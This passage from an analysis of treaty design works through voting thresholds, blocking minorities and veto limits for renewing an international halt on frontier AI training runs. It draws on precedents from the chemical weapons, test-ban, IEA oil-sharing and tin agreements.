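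Gould and Rablen set the chance that a country benefits from a proposal at 97.3 per cent, because EU governments cast about that share of their votes in favour. With so much agreement, the rule makes little difference. In the model, 0.023 per cent of proposals fail under the actual rule, compared with less than 0.0001 per cent under the one leaders without loss aversion would choose. Gould and Rablen also suggest that loss aversion makes leaders keep unanimity for too many subjects, which could matter more, but this draft leaves the relevant estimates blank.

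It does cite Axel Moberg, a member of Sweden's delegation, who reported that governments in the negotiations thought mainly about their ability to block. His account dates from 2002, five years before leaders agreed on the Lisbon rule, so it must describe an earlier round of talks. It is still direct testimony about what governments wanted from a voting rule.

Even if the estimate is right, it would not justify an 80 per cent threshold. Suppose leaders weigh the harm of a needless renewal 4.4 times as heavily as the harm of ending the halt too early. If the danger has an even chance of persisting, and each government judges it correctly with probability 0.7, the best threshold is nine votes out of fifteen, or 60 per cent.

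## Setting the thresholds and limiting the veto

Ackerman chose round percentages and accepted whatever blocking minorities they produced. In a small council it is safer to decide first which groups of states should be able to end the measure, then set the thresholds to match.

### From the blocking group to the threshold

Suppose the negotiators in the running example decide that the five permanent members should not be able to end a halt by themselves. The smallest group that can end it must then have six members. Rearranging the blocking-number formula gives a renewal threshold of 15 − 6 + 1 = 10 yes votes. The permanent members would need one elected member to join them, and four frontier-AI states would need two other governments. Any six elected members could also end the halt, because every state's vote counts equally.

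The treaty should state the threshold as a number of votes. "At least two-thirds of all members" also comes to ten, but "more than two-thirds" comes to eleven, which lets the five permanent members block again.

If renewal requires a fixed number of votes, the size of the blocking group changes when seats are added or suspended. If one elected member loses its vote and a renewal still needs ten, any five of the other fourteen members, including the permanent ones, can block it. If the Council grows to twenty seats, ten votes is only half, and eleven states must withhold their votes to block a renewal. Negotiators who care mainly about the size of the blocking group can require the votes of "all members entitled to vote except five". The threshold is then ten with fifteen voting members, nine with fourteen and fifteen with twenty, and the blocking number is always six.

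This works only on an all-members basis, where the drawback is that a supporter's absence counts as a refusal. Written or proxy voting would prevent some accidental absences. The Sixth International Tin Agreement, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1982), let any member authorise another to cast its votes.

The draft treaty's ten-member quorum should not apply to renewals. A renewal that needs eight yes votes already requires eight governments to take part, so the quorum's main effect would be to let six states end the halt by staying away.

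The last step of the schedule needs the most care, because every later renewal repeats it. If renewal requires eight votes, then nine, then ten from then on, the number of governments needed to block it falls from eight to seven to six. If each government independently supports each renewal with probability 0.8, a halt has about a 55 per cent chance of still being in force after 360 days, compared with about 2.5 per cent under Ackerman's schedule. Negotiators who think ending the halt too early is worse than keeping it too long could stop at eight or nine, since even ten is a high threshold in that case.

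Before settling the text, the drafter should recalculate the blocking number at each step with one seat suspended, with one seat added, and with the likely blocs voting as units.

### Who has to find the votes

In the running example, supporters of the halt have to gather enough votes. Other treaties differ in which side bears this burden, and some shift it to the other side during the life of a measure.

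Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the members of the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and eleven members can ensure it goes ahead by not voting to stop it. According to the *Executive Council* page of the OPCW, which administers the Convention, matters of substance usually need a two-thirds majority, and the Council has generally worked by consensus.

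The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO 2023) makes an inspection harder to start. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council have to approve one within 96 hours of the request. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members, 26, votes within 72 hours to stop it. An inspection normally lasts up to 60 days. Extending it by up to 70 more takes 26 votes, four fewer than starting it, whereas Ackerman's proposal would raise the threshold.

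The inspectors can also shift the burden of winning votes to members who want the inspection to continue. Once the inspection has passed the progress-report stage, the inspectors may recommend ending it. Their recommendation takes effect unless two-thirds of all members (34) vote against it within 72 hours, so 18 members can let the inspection end by not voting against the recommendation.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly oil-importing countries, gives a technical finding even more weight. If its secretariat finds that the group has lost, or can expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7 per cent of its normal consumption, member countries must restrain demand and share oil unless the Governing Board votes to stop the measures. Under the 2022 voting weights, a vote to stop them needs 23 of the 30 countries, holding at least 60 per cent of a combined weight based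 partly on oil consumption. Any eight countries can therefore block such a vote, as can the United States, Japan, Germany and France together.

If the secretariat later finds that the shortage has eased, the measures end unless the Board reaches the same large majority to keep them. Governments therefore need the same majority to overrule the secretariat whichever way it decides. When only one country is short of oil, stopping the measures takes 27 of the 30, so that country needs only three allies to keep them in place. These numbers may have changed, because ministers have since invited Latvia to become the 32nd member (IEA, 2024).

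The tin agreement tied its voting threshold to the size of the International Tin Council's stock. The Council bought tin to support the price and could hold up to 50,000 tonnes. Once its stock reached 70 per cent of the maximum, it could limit exports with a two-thirds majority among producing countries and another among consuming countries. At 80 per cent, when the glut was clearer, a simple majority of each group was enough. The limits usually lasted three months, and the Council had to declare a new control period to continue them.

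Each group had 1,000 votes, and no country could hold more than 450. If everyone voted, a country with 334 votes or more could block export limits alone at the 70 per cent level, but no country could do so at the 80 per cent level, where the evidence was stronger.

The next table sets out what happens under each rule if no vote reaches the required majority. It assumes that every member votes.

| Decision | Result without the required majority | Votes needed to change that result | Fewest members that can prevent the change |
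|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: stop a challenge inspection | Inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 | 11 |
| Nuclear tests: start an inspection | No inspection | 30 of 51 | 22 |
| Nuclear tests: stop after the progress report | Inspection continues | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Nuclear tests: extend beyond 60 days | Inspection ends | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Nuclear tests: continue against the inspectors' advice | Inspection ends | 34 of 51 | 18 |
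| Oil: stop measures after a finding of a group-wide shortage | Measures begin | 23 of 30 countries and 60% of combined weight | 4 |
| Oil: keep measures after a finding that the shortage has eased | Measures end | 23 of 30 countries and 60% of combined weight | 4 |
| Tin: limit exports, stock at 70% | No limits | Two-thirds of each group's votes | 1, with at least 334 votes |
| Tin: limit exports, stock at 80% | No limits | A majority of each group's votes | 2, with at least 500 votes in one group |

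The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons rules, so their texts are evidence of what negotiators would accept but not of how governments would vote. A halt on AI work would also be harder to accept than these terms were, because a test-ban inspection affects one country for at most 130 days, while a halt could cost several countries large amounts of income for much longer.

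The draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It requires a majority of its Council to approve a challenge inspection, so those who want an inspection must win the votes. A drafter could reverse this for a halt by having it continue until eight governments vote to end it. Four frontier-AI states that wanted to end it would then need four others to join them. But the halt would no longer lapse automatically, so governments would not have to argue regularly about whether it is still necessary. A compromise closer to the test-ban treaty would let a halt approved by ten governments run for a fixed period, unless eight vote to end it sooner, and then require a new approval.

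### Minimum groups and excluded states

In a council where each state has one vote, a minimum size for blocking groups, like the EU's four-state rule, only restates the threshold. Requiring at least six states to block a renewal in the fifteen-seat Council is the same as letting ten votes pass it. A treaty with both this rule and a twelve-vote threshold would contradict itself.

In a weighted council, requiring a minimum number of states to block a renewal can remove a single state's veto. In the ten-state council used earlier, state A has a veto at the 80 per cent threshold. If at least three states have to refuse, A loses its veto but can still block with any two of the small states, which may ask for little in return. The rule can also let states with little practical control over a halt decide whether to renew it. In the example that weighted votes by computing capacity, state X had 75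 per cent of the capacity. A four-state minimum would let the other governments renew a halt over X's objection, even though most of the machines would be on X's territory.

Under both inspection treaties, the state that requests an inspection and the state that would undergo it do not vote. Excluding them seems an obvious way to stop them judging their own case, but the threshold remains a share of all members.

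Excluding both states from the vote helps the side that does not have to reach the threshold. If both sit on the chemical weapons Council, 39 members can vote and 31 must still agree to stop the inspection, so nine members can protect it instead of eleven. On the test-ban Council, an inspection needs 30 votes to start, so the same exclusion lets 20 members block it instead of 22.

A renewal resembles the test-ban case. At an 80 per cent threshold, excluding one state from the fifteen-seat Council has the same effect as suspending its vote and lowers the blocking number from four to three. The table shows what happens if the treaty excludes more states.

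| States excluded | Voters left | Votes needed at 80% of voters | Blocking number | Blocking number if twelve votes are still required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 3 | No renewal can pass |

The drafter can avoid this by fixing the number of refusals needed to block renewal. If that number is six, excluding one of the fifteen states lowers the renewal threshold from ten votes to nine. But if four states are excluded, six of the remaining eleven could keep a worldwide halt in force over the objections of the countries it restricts most. Exclusion is therefore better suited to a pause on one country's training run than to a general halt, where excluding every interested government would leave the decision to those that bear almost none of the burden.

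### Separate majorities for two groups

The tin agreement counted producers and consumers separately so that neither could impose its wishes on the other. An earlier agreement, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1956), had already defined majorities this way. For some decisions, the *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* (1983) also required the votes of at least half the members voting in each group, so that a few countries with many votes could not carry a decision for their whole group.

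The Council could likewise require a majority of the four frontier-AI states and a majority of the other eleven, so that a renewal would need three votes from the first group and six from the second. Two frontier-AI states could then end the halt, whereas under an 80 per cent threshold it would take four states. Separate majorities protect each group from the other, but they do so by making a renewal easier to block.

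To limit the veto, the treaty can apply the group test to refusals instead. A renewal might fail only if at least two frontier-AI states and at least four other states refused, or if any eight members did. The smallest blocking group would have six members. The four frontier-AI states could not end the halt without four others, and states without developers could not end it on their own unless eight of them refused.

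The treaty would need a way to decide which states belong to which group. The United Nations Treaty Series text assigned each country to a category only with that country's consent and recalculated votes every year. Tin production and consumption were fairly easy to measure, but it is less clear which states are at the AI frontier. Two refusals from the smaller group would also carry enough weight that a government might build data centres, or decline to report them, to be placed in the group it prefers.

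### A lower threshold after a technical finding

Under the oil and test-ban rules, expert findings change how many votes a government needs. A halt could work the same way. Renewal would need eight votes if an independent panel finds that the danger persists, and ten if it does not.

The size of this reduction should depend on how reliable the panel is. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, each government is right with probability *c*, and all of them judge independently. The gap between the best thresholds with and without a finding is about

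ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

With *c* at 0.7, a panel that is right 80% of the time justifies a gap of 1.6 votes, and one that is right 95% of the time justifies a gap of 3.5. A rule that lowered the threshold from twelve votes to eight would have a gap of four, so it would rely heavily on the panel's accuracy.

With the less reliable panel, the eight-or-ten rule would end the halt while the danger persists in about 10 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent under a constant threshold of nine. It would renew the halt needlessly in 1.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent. The rule does slightly better on both counts only if governments also use their own judgement. If they simply adopt the panel's view, their votes add no evidence and the result depends almost entirely on the panel.

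The main difficulty is the panel's independence. In the draft treaty, the technical review division is part of the secretariat, whose Director-General would have ordered the halt. An outside panel would find it easier to disagree with that decision, but governments would fight over its membership. Ackerman's method for choosing the heads of oversight committees could help. The opposition would propose three candidates, and the majority would pick the one it found least offensive. Similarly, governments that had voted against the halt could propose three people to chair the panel, and the halt's supporters could choose one.

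Ackerman also points to Ethiopia's constitution, which creates an inquiry board during an emergency to advise the legislature on any request for an extension. The board's advice does not change the majority required, so governments unwilling to let experts change a threshold might still accept this milder version of the same idea.

The treaty also has to cover the case where the panel reaches no finding. A frontier-AI state could refuse access to its laboratories, leaving the panel without evidence and raising the threshold to ten. Treating a refusal of access as a finding that the danger persists would remove the incentive to refuse. For ordinary delays, the IEA lets any member ask for a finding and, if the secretariat has not made one within 72 hours, take the question to the governments.

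### Narrowing the halt instead of ending it

A failed renewal normally ends the whole measure, but a treaty could instead let a weaker version survive with fewer votes. Suppose the Director-General has lowered the limit on training runs from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Twelve yes votes would keep the lower limit. Eight to eleven would raise it to an intermediate level that the treaty had fixed in advance, and fewer than eight would restore the original limit. Four states could then weaken the restriction by withholding their votes, but it would take eight to end it.

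This weakens the bargaining position of the last supporter. In the earlier bargaining example, a government could demand almost €1.1 billion from the other eleven supporters for the twelfth vote. If the core halt kept 60 per cent of the benefit, a failed renewal would cost those eleven €440 million in total, so they would pay no more than that for the twelfth vote.

Opponents could narrow the halt again at every renewal, much as Russia's bargaining reduced the Syrian aid crossings from four to one. The treaty should therefore allow only one reduction, after which eight votes would renew the core each time. A Director-General who expects the reduction might also issue a broader order than necessary at the start, to leave room for concessions. An intermediate limit may also give up most of the protection at once if, for example, a new training method is dangerous at any scale.

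### Restarting a halt that has lapsed

All of these designs also need a rule against restarting a lapsed halt at the lowest threshold. Under Ackerman's rule, the threshold for a new declaration falls only on the schedule by which it rose. If a halt lapsed at the fourth renewal, restarting it would require twelve votes immediately, eleven after thirty days, nine after sixty and eight after ninety.

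His footnote does not specify the threshold for the restarted halt's first renewal. Suppose eleven governments support the halt. They lose the fourth renewal vote, wait thirty days and restart it with eleven votes. If the next renewal needs twelve, the halt lapses again after thirty days, and the eleven can keep it in force every other month. If the schedule begins again at eight, they can renew three times before they need a twelfth vote, and the halt is in force for four months out of every five. The treaty should therefore specify that the threshold continues to rise from the level at which the halt restarted.

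Even a halt that applies only every other month might disrupt a six-month training run. Governments that want a lapse to bring real relief could make the threshold fall more slowly than it rose, for example by one step every sixty days.

The rule also has to bind the Director-General, whose first order lasts thirty days without a vote. Otherwise, they could reissue the order each time the Council failed to renew it, and the Council's thresholds would hardly matter. While the threshold for a new halt remains above eight, any order that repeats the lapsed one should need the Council's approval before it takes effect.

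Someone must then decide whether an order repeats the old one. A limit of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would stop almost the same work as one of 10^23, so the test should be the order's practical effect. A strict ban on new orders would go too far, because an unrelated danger could appear a week after a halt lapses. The independent panel could allow an immediate order if it found that the danger was new, although this would give its members another reason to expect political pressure.

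### Four designs for the fifteen-seat Council

The table compares the blocking numbers at the last step of each schedule. All four designs measure yes votes against the total membership, drop the quorum for renewals and include a reissue rule that binds the Director-General.

| Design | Blocking number at the last step | Can the five permanent members block alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
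| Ackerman's schedule: 8, 9, 11, then 12 votes | 4 | Yes, from the third renewal | Any four governments can end the halt, whatever their reason |
| Stop at ten: 8, 9, then 10 votes | 6 | No, they need one elected member | Ten governments that always vote together can renew it indefinitely |
| Technical finding: 8 votes with a finding that the danger persists, 10 without | 8 with a finding, 6 without | No | Much of the power passes to the panel and to those who appoint it |
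| Narrowing: 12 votes to keep the full halt, 8 to keep a core | 4 to narrow it, 8 to end it | They can narrow it but not end it | A narrower halt may give little protection |
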